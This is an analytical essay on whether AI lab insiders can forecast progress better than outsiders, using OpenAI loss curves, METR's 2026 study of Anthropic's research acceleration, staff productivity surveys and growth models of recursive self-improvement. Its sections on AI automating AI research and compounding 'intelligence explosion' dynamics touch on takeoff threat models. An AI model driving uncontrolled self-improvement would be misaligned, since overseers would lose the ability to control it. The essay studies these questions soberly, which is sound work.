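Reasoning is the largest known gap between a model's loss and its abilities. Pachocki concedes that a chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity, so the loss could stay almost flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems.

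Labs also use similar curves to track the later stages of training. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* describes a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Scores on a technical benchmark rose when OpenAI trained the model for longer and when it let the model think for longer. The chart showed compute on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains took ever larger increases in compute. Because OpenAI left the actual amounts off the axis, only its staff knew whether an expert-level answer cost a few dollars or a fortune.

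### Objections to the measurement

Even as a measure of pretraining, the published series has problems. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to another with GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so it rises when the same text is split into fewer tokens, even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose a model's total loss on a line of code is 12. If the old tokenizer splits the line into 15 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.80. If the new one splits it into 14, the log-perplexity is 0.86.

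An error of that size would matter on a chart where 0.15 separates GPT-4 from the model that solved open problems. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, and the new tokenizer does split code into fewer pieces, the chart understates progress after GPT-4. The change couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests that labs may need to report bits per byte instead. This divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

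bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

If the line in the example is 45 bytes long, both tokenizers give about 0.38. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes another way to adjust for tokenizers.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is small. A small set can still allow a fair comparison between models, since they are all tested on the same text, but it makes the result more sensitive to a few unusual files. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

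The choice of code matters more, I'd expect, than the sample's size.

A lab that puts more code into its training mix will lower its model's loss on code, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart for a related reason. He says their skill at predicting code is a poor measure of their general ability, given what OpenAI trained them on. He used loss on company code because OpenAI relies on that measure most.

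Comparing labs is even harder, because each has its own data and test sets. Microsoft is an exception because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Suleyman reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's base model, close to the figure for the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. No other lab had published a figure on that test set when Mowshowitz wrote. For now, the series is most useful for comparing OpenAI's models with one another. Pachocki wants to use it for more, including common limits on development across the industry.

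### Mathematics from unreleased models

The mathematics results show what outsiders can check and what they have to take on trust. In autumn 2026, *anaguma's Shortform* on LessWrong relayed an account by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. OpenAI researchers had told him that an internal model had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. According to the post, this would resolve one of the Millennium Prize problems if correct.

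Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent a year on the same problem with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had put their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster worried that OpenAI might have trained on them. A correct proof would not show whether it had. Only OpenAI has the records that could show what the model had seen, how much help it had, and how many attempts failed.

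By late November, Mowshowitz was reporting in *AI #196* that Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone who has never used the model can verify such a proof by running the check and confirming that the formal statement matches the original problem. Private access therefore helps much less in judging a result like this than in judging a claim about productivity.

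Insiders seem to have had little warning of the jump. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. An employee who followed those tests would have known about the breakthrough as it happened, but the previous year's results gave no obvious sign of when it would come.

### How early insiders knew in the past

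OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so staff with access knew about it seven months early. Their information was unusually valuable because GPT-4 led the field for about a year after its release, which no model has done since, according to Epoch AI's capability index. Someone who used it in August 2022 had seen roughly what the best public model could do until early 2024, though they couldn't have known that rivals would take so long to match it.

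The reasoning research gave OpenAI a longer lead. Pachocki writes that a project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results in mid-2023, and that he and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetime. OpenAI released a preview of o1 about 14 months later, in September 2024. Well-informed outsiders had some hints before then, because Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023. After its release, o1 led Epoch AI's index for a little over three months.

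This is the strongest historical case for deferring to an insider, but it has a selection problem. Pachocki tells the story because the method worked. Researchers at every lab have probably been excited by results that came to nothing, and few of them write essays about it. A forecaster who hears that a lab has "something big" needs to know how often such claims have turned out to be true.

Labs also learned early how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. In March 2022, a DeepMind study of more than 400 training runs reported that the large models of the day had been trained on far too little data for their size. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat one four times as large that had used the same compute. The experiments must have taken months, so DeepMind's staff knew the result before the public did, though how long before isn't on record. During that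 time they had good reason to expect better models from the same chips, and an outsider who extrapolated from the old way of dividing compute would have been too pessimistic.

### When insiders expected too much

In May 2024, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that he expected Orion, a model then in training, to be significantly better than the previous flagship. By November, employees who had used Orion had told The Information that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion might not beat earlier models at coding. In June, Obsolete had predicted a smaller jump, based on the lack of progress since GPT-4, shortages of good data and rumours from people in the labs.

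OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it was widely seen as disappointing. The article quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Altman's forecast failed, but nothing public shows that Orion missed its predicted loss. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that Orion's loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. The more likely mistake was assuming that a lower loss would make a much better product. Employees who had tested the finished model knew more than Altman had while it was training, and their private information suggested slower progress.

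Other labs had similar trouble that autumn, though accounts differ. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large training runs. It also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had performed as the scaling curves implied, and that Anthropic held it back because it was more useful for generating training data for a smaller, cheaper model. An employee who had seen the training curve could tell which account was true, but an outsider would know only that Opus had not been released.

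Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own lab, told Reuters at the time that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had an incentive to say so because his new company had much less money to spend on compute. His claim fits OpenAI's flat losses over the following year, but it doesn't fit what happened after that.

Some outsiders did better on that point with public information. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that OpenAI had cut back because it was concentrating on post-training with a smaller model. You's explanation was that following the old trend with GPT-5 would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Both explanations made the pause look temporary, and the losses of 2026 suggest it was.

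### Pachocki's promise of April 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He was largely right about the improvements. Within about seven months OpenAI had models with a much lower loss, and at least one of them was producing mathematical results that few people had expected so soon.

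Broader measures moved less dramatically. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 or 15 since 2024. The index averages over many tests, so it could miss a leap in one field, and it doesn't yet settle how the later models compare. But a forecaster who extended the public trend in April would have come close to Astra's score without any input from Pachocki.

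His promise was also too vague to be clearly proven wrong. A chief scientist will probably say something optimistic at a product launch whatever the private data looks like. If he would do so 95% of the time when large improvements are coming and 80% of the time when they aren't, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Altman's remarks about Orion were similar. If Pachocki had said in April that OpenAI would reach a log-perplexity of 0.76 by the autumn, listeners could have scored his forecast.

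### How far ahead lab data reaches

The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, roughly indicates how long a technical lead lasts. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on its index. That estimate predates the fall in OpenAI's losses, so the gap may have grown.

Scores may also understate the lag in methods, as Buck Shlegeris conceded, and Microsoft's efficiency claim suggests a longer lag in pretraining. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a 4- to 12-fold advantage equals 16 to 29 months of progress. If the halving time is now four months, it equals 8 to 14 months. Microsoft made the claim about its own product, and it isn't a typical follower because it has a licence to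 OpenAI's intellectual property. Still, training methods could lag by a year while scores lag by a few months.

How far ahead of the public insiders are therefore depends on what they know. Staff who have used a finished model are usually about three months ahead, or more if the lab delays its release. Staff who have seen the small training runs for the next model can estimate its loss perhaps six months to a year before its release, but they have much less idea of what it will be able to do. Discovering a new training method can put people more than a year ahead, but such methods are rare and hard to recognise at the time.

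Beyond about two years, the lab would have to forecast the loss of a model trained with methods nobody has invented yet. It can extend its curves using the chips it has ordered and guess how quickly its methods will improve, but an outsider can do the same calculation more crudely. Jack Clark's forecast of an AI-built successor runs to the end of 2028. Lab data covers the first part of that period well, but the rest depends heavily on how fast researchers, or their AI systems, find better training methods.

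## Judging whether AI speeds up AI research, and whether that can compound

If AI is already helping researchers find better training methods, those methods will arrive sooner, and so will later milestones. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence on whether this is happening. It is also a good test of how useful private lab data is, because METR's evaluators began with roughly an informed outsider's view and reported how it changed.

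### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the summary that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, they had the history of the company's training efficiency and records that credited progress to particular employees, as well as scores for unreleased models, compute records and about 15 interviews. They could also see how much code Anthropic's staff produced and how much the company spent on running AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small number of items and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews.

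The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The figure of 1.3 is outside the statistical interval, which covers only the error in fitting trends to the scores. METR also has to allow for the possibility that the index is a poor guide to capability, or that the earlier period is a poor baseline.

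METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing and contributing to progress, but it did not grow faster than before, so something else has to explain the extra progress. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the old progress came from more compute and half from better methods. If overall progress is now 1.9 times as fast and compute still contributes 0.5, better methods must contribute 1.4, which is 2.8 times as much as before. A doubling of overall progress is a demanding claim because the contribution from better methods must more than double.

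METR's staff had doubted that it would happen for much the same reason. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch, includes their explanation that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on compute, so a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in other inputs. Most of the team now believe the speed-up is about twofold, though they still disagree among themselves. Their change of mind is stronger evidence than a confident statement from someone who had always expected the result.

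### What the unreleased models added

A figure close to METR's estimate was already public. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document Anthropic published about that model's abilities and risks, had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its estimate was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Learning METR's result should have moved a reader of the card from 1.7 to 1.9, a small change compared with the uncertainty around either figure.

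The unreleased models mattered more for the shape of the trend. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that its best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 was close to that trend, but Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Based on those results, Mythos could have been a one-off jump.

A one-off jump raises the measured growth rate for a while even if nothing else changes. In a year that includes a jump of 5.8 points, a company on the old trend would gain 19.4 points instead of 13.6, an apparent acceleration of 1.43 times. Over two years without a second jump, the ratio would fall to 1.21. A lasting acceleration would not fade, so models that come after the jump are much more informative than the model where it occurred. METR had the scores of three such later models before the public did.

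These scores count against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the points also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which would make the lasting speed-up smaller than 1.9. The internal models may also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on the graph as public models, and their scores differ from those models' by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of about 29 points a year. dprkay takes this to mean that each internal model came from the same pretrained model as its public counterpart.

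A forecaster who had read everything Anthropic published in August 2026 would still have been somewhat behind people with the private data in judging how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said in that month's risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed a private version of the report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

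### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Of the study's findings, this attribution matters most for recursive self-improvement, but it is harder to check than the growth in scores because nobody can observe how quickly Anthropic would have progressed last year without AI.

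The figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past. Research acceleration compares it with the same company today without AI's help, so the two figures will differ if anything else has changed. With a total acceleration of 1.9, the increase over the old rate is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times the old rate without it:

research acceleration = 1.9 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

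The result depends on both uncertain numbers. The table also shows the result if AI caused half of the increase. It assumes that AI contributed very little in the earlier period.

| Pace compared with the old rate | Research acceleration if AI caused half of the increase | Research acceleration if AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Most of these values are below 2, so Anthropic could have been right that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, even while its models were improving nearly twice as fast as before.

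The distinction also affects whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own safety thresholds. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy counts the threshold as met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible explanation for the speed-up. On this reading, AI doesn't need to have doubled the pace by itself. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

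Her conclusion depends on which earlier rate is used as the baseline. Suppose a company gained 10 points a year in the first half of the earlier period and 20 in the second, for an average of 15. If it now gains 28.5 points a year, its pace is 1.9 times the average but 1.4 times the fastest earlier rate. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

The earlier period may have contained two different trends. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. Three of them, taken together, fit best with one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which improved about two to three times as fast and also made a one-off jump. The fourth, an index built from unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when labs introduced reasoning models. If Anthropic's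 own scores followed the same pattern, part of the 1.9 might come from comparing the ordinary pace of reasoning models with an average that includes the slower progress of earlier models.

This earlier acceleration was about as large as the one METR found, but happened when AI was much less useful for research. Epoch AI lists several changes that coincided at that time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a lab rewards a model for good answers. A doubling can come from one very good idea, so it is not by itself a sign that AI is doing the research. Anthropic's researchers may have had another such idea in late 2025.

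Rising inputs are the other main alternative explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic could have hired more researchers, bought more training data or given its staff more chips for experiments. METR had headcount figures and records of who had contributed to which improvements, so it was in a much better position than an outsider to separate these causes. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because of Anthropic's redactions. It makes sense to give the 80% figure some weight as the judgement of people who have seen the records, but less than the 1.9.

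A controlled experiment would be better. Anthropic could take its latest model away from randomly chosen research teams and compare what they achieve over several months with what the other teams achieve. Staff would probably hate this. METR found that many developers won't work without AI, which prevented it from running a new randomised trial of AI's effect on their productivity. Even a successful trial would miss the benefits that spread between teams, such as a better training method that one team finds with AI and everybody then uses.

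### Why other indexes look different

Epoch AI's public index has stayed close to its earlier trend, but this doesn't contradict METR's result. The public index tracks the best released model from any company, while METR's estimate tracks only Anthropic and includes its unreleased models. Anthropic could speed up a great deal by catching up with a rival while the frontier hardly moved. The two indexes also use different tests.

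But it does limit how far METR's result applies. Someone forecasting progress across the industry shouldn't double the public trend because one lab has doubled its own. At OpenAI, Pachocki credited AI with only a smaller share of the recent fall in pretraining loss. The two labs may really differ, or Anthropic's index, which includes everything after pretraining, may capture gains from AI that OpenAI's loss figures miss.

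The AECI also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Labs can train models directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness for research. Scores could also rise more slowly than usefulness, since METR saw signs that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

Anthropic publishes another measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, it reported that this share had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role, so the result would also change if they gave higher or lower ratings for the same work.

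Two data points can't show which curve this rise will follow, and different curves give very different forecasts. On a straight line, the share would pass 50% around February 2027 and reach 100% about a year later. But new technologies often spread along an S-curve, on which the odds grow by a constant factor each month. If the share was 1% in February, its odds rose about 35-fold in six months, and the same curve would put it at 50% in October 2026 and 90% by early 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which has Claude leading research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and plausibly near full automation by the end of that year.

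The index also doesn't measure speed. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making research a quarter faster, especially if people give it the easy or less urgent parts first. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A rise in Claude's share from 26% to 50% would be more convincing evidence of a short timeline if the added work included some of those contributions.

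McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its scaling policy. The analysis would be most useful if it included the rate of progress in the fastest earlier period, the growth in research staff and experiment compute, and the method behind any claim about AI's share. These details would do more to settle the dispute than a new estimate of total acceleration.

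### Why a 12-fold productivity gain is not 12-fold progress

In October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. That was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. If research were 12 times faster, Anthropic would make a year's worth of progress every month, but its benchmark scores don't show progress that fast.

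People are bad at estimating their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools are much better now and Anthropic's staff are used to them, so they may not make the same error, but being confident in an estimate doesn't make it accurate. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it gave an earlier staff survey little weight because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The October figures came from informal Slack polls, which METR called very weak evidence because people answered with little effort.

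Earlier surveys have the same problem. In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic put the median gain from Opus 4.6 at 2 times, and the later average for Mythos was 4 times. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that heavy AI users were more likely to respond, and cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the true gain in labour productivity was around 1.6 times, not 4. METR's *Featured Research* describes a separate survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, though METR was sceptical even of that range.

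Now suppose that the staff are right, but that the 12-fold gain applies to only 55% of the work that progress requires. The rest, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before. The total speed-up is

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) = 1 / 0.496 ≈ 2.0.

So a sincere and accurate report of 12-fold gains on part of the work is compatible with METR's estimate for the whole company. The example assumes that this part makes up 55% of the work, in which case further gains on it add little. A 6-fold gain on that part speeds up the total by a factor of 1.85. Doubling the gain to 12-fold makes progress only 9% faster, and even an infinite gain would not raise the total speed-up above about 2.2. To go much faster, AI would have to help with the other 45%.

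The calculation assumes that the slow part is fixed and nobody can work around it. Greenblatt has suggested a more flexible formula, in which researchers can partly make up for a shortage of compute:

speed of research = (researcher productivity)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

The 0.55 here is an exponent rather than a share of the tasks, and it gives a different answer. If researchers were truly 12 times as productive and compute were unchanged, research would go 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. So if the formula is about right, staff must be overestimating their productivity. For research to go 1.6 times as fast, researchers would need to be about 2.4 times as productive, well below 12. If compute growth still provides half of the old rate of progress, as in the earlier illustration, AI must roughly double the rate at which methods improve, and researchers would need to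 be about 3.7 times as productive, which is also well below 12.

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times for labour gives a speed-up of 1.3 times, the top of his forecast for 2026. METR's result therefore suggests that he underestimated how much AI helps researchers, how much their extra productivity matters, or both.

### Estimating productivity from code

Anthropic has also published a figure that doesn't rely on self-assessment. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used this figure to model how much more productive they had become overall. He stresses that the model is his own and that others at METR disagree with it.

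His simplest version treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. Let s be the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and M the increase in code. If AI doesn't help with anything else, the increase in their total output is

U = M^s.

Kwa takes s to be one half, so U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes that coding and other work are moderately good substitutes for each other, and the real answer might depend on how true that is. If they are strong complements, more code is nearly useless without more thinking, but if they are close substitutes, researchers can replace some of the thinking with quick experiments that an AI writes.

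To test this, Kwa uses a more general model with an elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when coding and other work are perfect complements, and higher when they can replace each other more easily. Let g be the increase in code produced per hour of coding. Then

U = [s × g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Since Anthropic reported M, he can work out g and U for each value of σ:

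| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up g | Share of time now spent coding | Total productivity gain U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes because two effects almost cancel at this level of output. If coding and thinking are strong complements, researchers would spend any time they save on thinking, so they would produce 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also free a lot of time for everything else. If the two are close substitutes, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up would account for the same amount of code. To a first approximation, the effects cancel exactly when M is e², or about 7.4. Coding and thinking can't be perfect complements here, because code output could then at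 most double.

Private lab data could narrow this down further. If Anthropic recorded how its researchers divide their time, the third column would show which value of σ is closest to the truth. But the bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as much code when they could use AI (range 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves an increase of 4.4 times. Kwa combines this with a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than routine code, and gets a total gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times. He doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, before output grew from 2.5 times the baseline to 5.8 and then 8 times.

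Researchers may also use AI to produce things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Some METR staff have used it to redo a whole project's statistics for one sanity check, which adds many lines but only a little value. On the other hand, the model leaves out AI's help with reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI made that work just 1.3 times faster, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

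Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 times from coding agents alone. Greenblatt's formula converts that to a research speed-up of 1.65, close to the 1.6 that follows from METR's central figures. The match is encouraging, but the estimates describe different months and each could easily be wrong by half. Still, the match suggests that a research speed-up well below 2 is compatible with both the code figures and the acceleration in benchmark scores.

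### When faster research makes itself faster still

A research speed-up of 1.6 would bring the next few models forward by months. It would bring distant milestones forward by much more if better AI made research faster, which produced still better AI, and so on. METR's *Notes* describe a July 2026 paper on this question, which models whether such feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Economists who study growth through research often start from an equation like this one:

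growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which here could mean training efficiency. R is research effort, including AI's work, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, since teams working at the same time will duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

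Suppose AI does all of the research and R rises in proportion to A. Then R^λ is proportional to A^λ, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If β is larger, A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls. If they are equal, A grows at a steady exponential rate.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the growth rate of A rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23, every time A doubles. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9.7 and the third 7.9. The infinite series of doublings takes 64 months in total, so technology in this model would become infinite in a little over five years. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.8, the first three doublings would take 12, 14.8 and 18.2 months.

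Growth can't become infinite, partly because each trip around the loop takes time. A lab has to train a new model, test it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of each trip the generation time and shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential. Microsoft's recent pretraining run took 38 days, so for now each trip would take weeks.

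Experiment compute can stop the feedback much earlier. AI can supply more research labour, but a new idea still has to be tested on chips. If the supply of chips is fixed and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour is right, a doubling of AI labour raises R by only 2^0.55. The condition for accelerating growth then becomes

0.55 × λ > β.

With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the left side is 0.44, so the growth rate falls over time. Growth slows when compute is fixed, even with the same returns to research that led to an explosion when all inputs could grow. If labour and compute are stronger complements than the formula assumes, fixed compute limits growth even more.

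But compute is currently growing, by about threefold a year on Kwa's estimate. In Greenblatt's formula, that would raise research input 1.6-fold a year even with no change in labour. If compute keeps growing, even feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can raise the long-run rate of progress. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, replacing a fixed number of researchers with AI labour that grows along with A would make long-run progress about 1.5 times as fast for any given growth in compute, but progress would not keep accelerating after that. An increase of the size METR found could therefore be a shift to a permanently faster rate of progress or an early stage of a much larger speedup.

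### Which parts of the equation a lab can measure

| Quantity | What a lab's records can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of A | How much less compute a new recipe needs for the same result | Whether the gain holds at full size and for open-ended work |
| Research effort R | Staff, experiment compute and spending on AI agents | How many human researchers the AI work is worth |
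| λ and β | Their ratio, from a long period of steady progress | Each one separately, and whether the ratio will last |
| Labour against compute | How teams perform with different experiment budgets | What happens when AI labour is far more plentiful than today |
| Generation time | The dates of each training run and its first internal use | How much shorter the process could become |

The ratio is what decides whether growth accelerates when every input can rise with A. If past growth was steady, the rise in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so

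λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R.

For example, if training efficiency tripled each year while research effort doubled, the ratio is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. This is above 1, so the feedback would be strong enough if AI could supply every input. If compute is fixed, the ratio is multiplied by 0.55 and falls to 0.87, which is too low. A lab has much better data for this calculation than an outsider does. But it still needs a good measure of research effort, and the dispute over staff productivity shows how hard that is to get once AI does much of the work. An estimate from when people did the research may also not apply when AI does it.

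METR looked for practical limits and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Since Anthropic redacted the analysis, outsiders can't see which bottlenecks looked serious at first or why METR changed its mind.

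The finding should move a forecast a little. Suppose METR would report no bottleneck 90% of the time if there was none, and would miss a real bottleneck 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, so someone who was 60% confident that the next year is free of bottlenecks should become 73% confident. The finding is much weaker evidence about 2028, when AI labour may be far more abundant and chips correspondingly scarce. Continued progress is also an easier standard to meet than continued acceleration.

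Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar conditional extrapolation to full recursive self-improvement. Most of the disagreement is over whether the acceleration does compound. In September 2026, Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was, and he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, models may be getting much better at well-specified work without taking over the harder parts of research, and those parts would limit the compounding.

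The next few Anthropic models will help distinguish these possibilities. At the recent rate of about 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic would gain 14.5 points in six months. If its average pace rose by half, it would gain almost 22. The difference of about 7 points is only slightly more than the amount by which Mythos Preview beat the old trend, so one unusually large model could look like compounding. Better evidence would be several models in a row that each improve faster than the last, with training compute still growing at its old rate and most of the extra gains coming from methods that AI helped to find. Anthropic's staff could see this in their training records months before the public sees it in released models.

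## Judging whether benchmark success carries over to open-ended work

Benchmarks mostly leave out the harder, open-ended parts of research, such as choosing a question and noticing that a good-looking result is wrong. A record score on an internal test is therefore good evidence about the next model but much weaker evidence about open-ended research. The labs also have better evidence in their records of what happens when their own researchers hand real work to AI agents. OpenAI began publishing figures from its records in September 2026.

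### What benchmarks leave out

Developers want benchmarks that are cheap to run on every new model and give scores nobody can dispute, which is much easier if the instructions are clear and a program can check the answers. The design rules of HCAST, one of the task sets behind METR's time horizons, require unambiguous instructions, a simple scoring function for every task, and no interaction with other people, as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. In a list of differences between its tasks and real ones, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR also says that few of its tasks require careful use of a scarce resource or punish mistakes.

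METR tried to find out how much messiness matters by scoring each task's messiness out of 16. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in its original 2025 study averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Its results were fairly consistent across tidier and messier tasks, but the comparison didn't include any task as messy as writing a research paper.

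Taking tasks from real projects only partly solves the problem. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which compares automatic scoring with a fuller review, used 18 issues from two large open-source projects. METR chose only issues for which the original developer had written automatic tests, so even this sample of real work leaned towards tasks a program can check.

Time horizons have other limits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who knows the project well might need far less time. For the longest tasks, the human times are often guesses, as METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) concedes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Few tasks are also long enough to challenge the best models. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder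 to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

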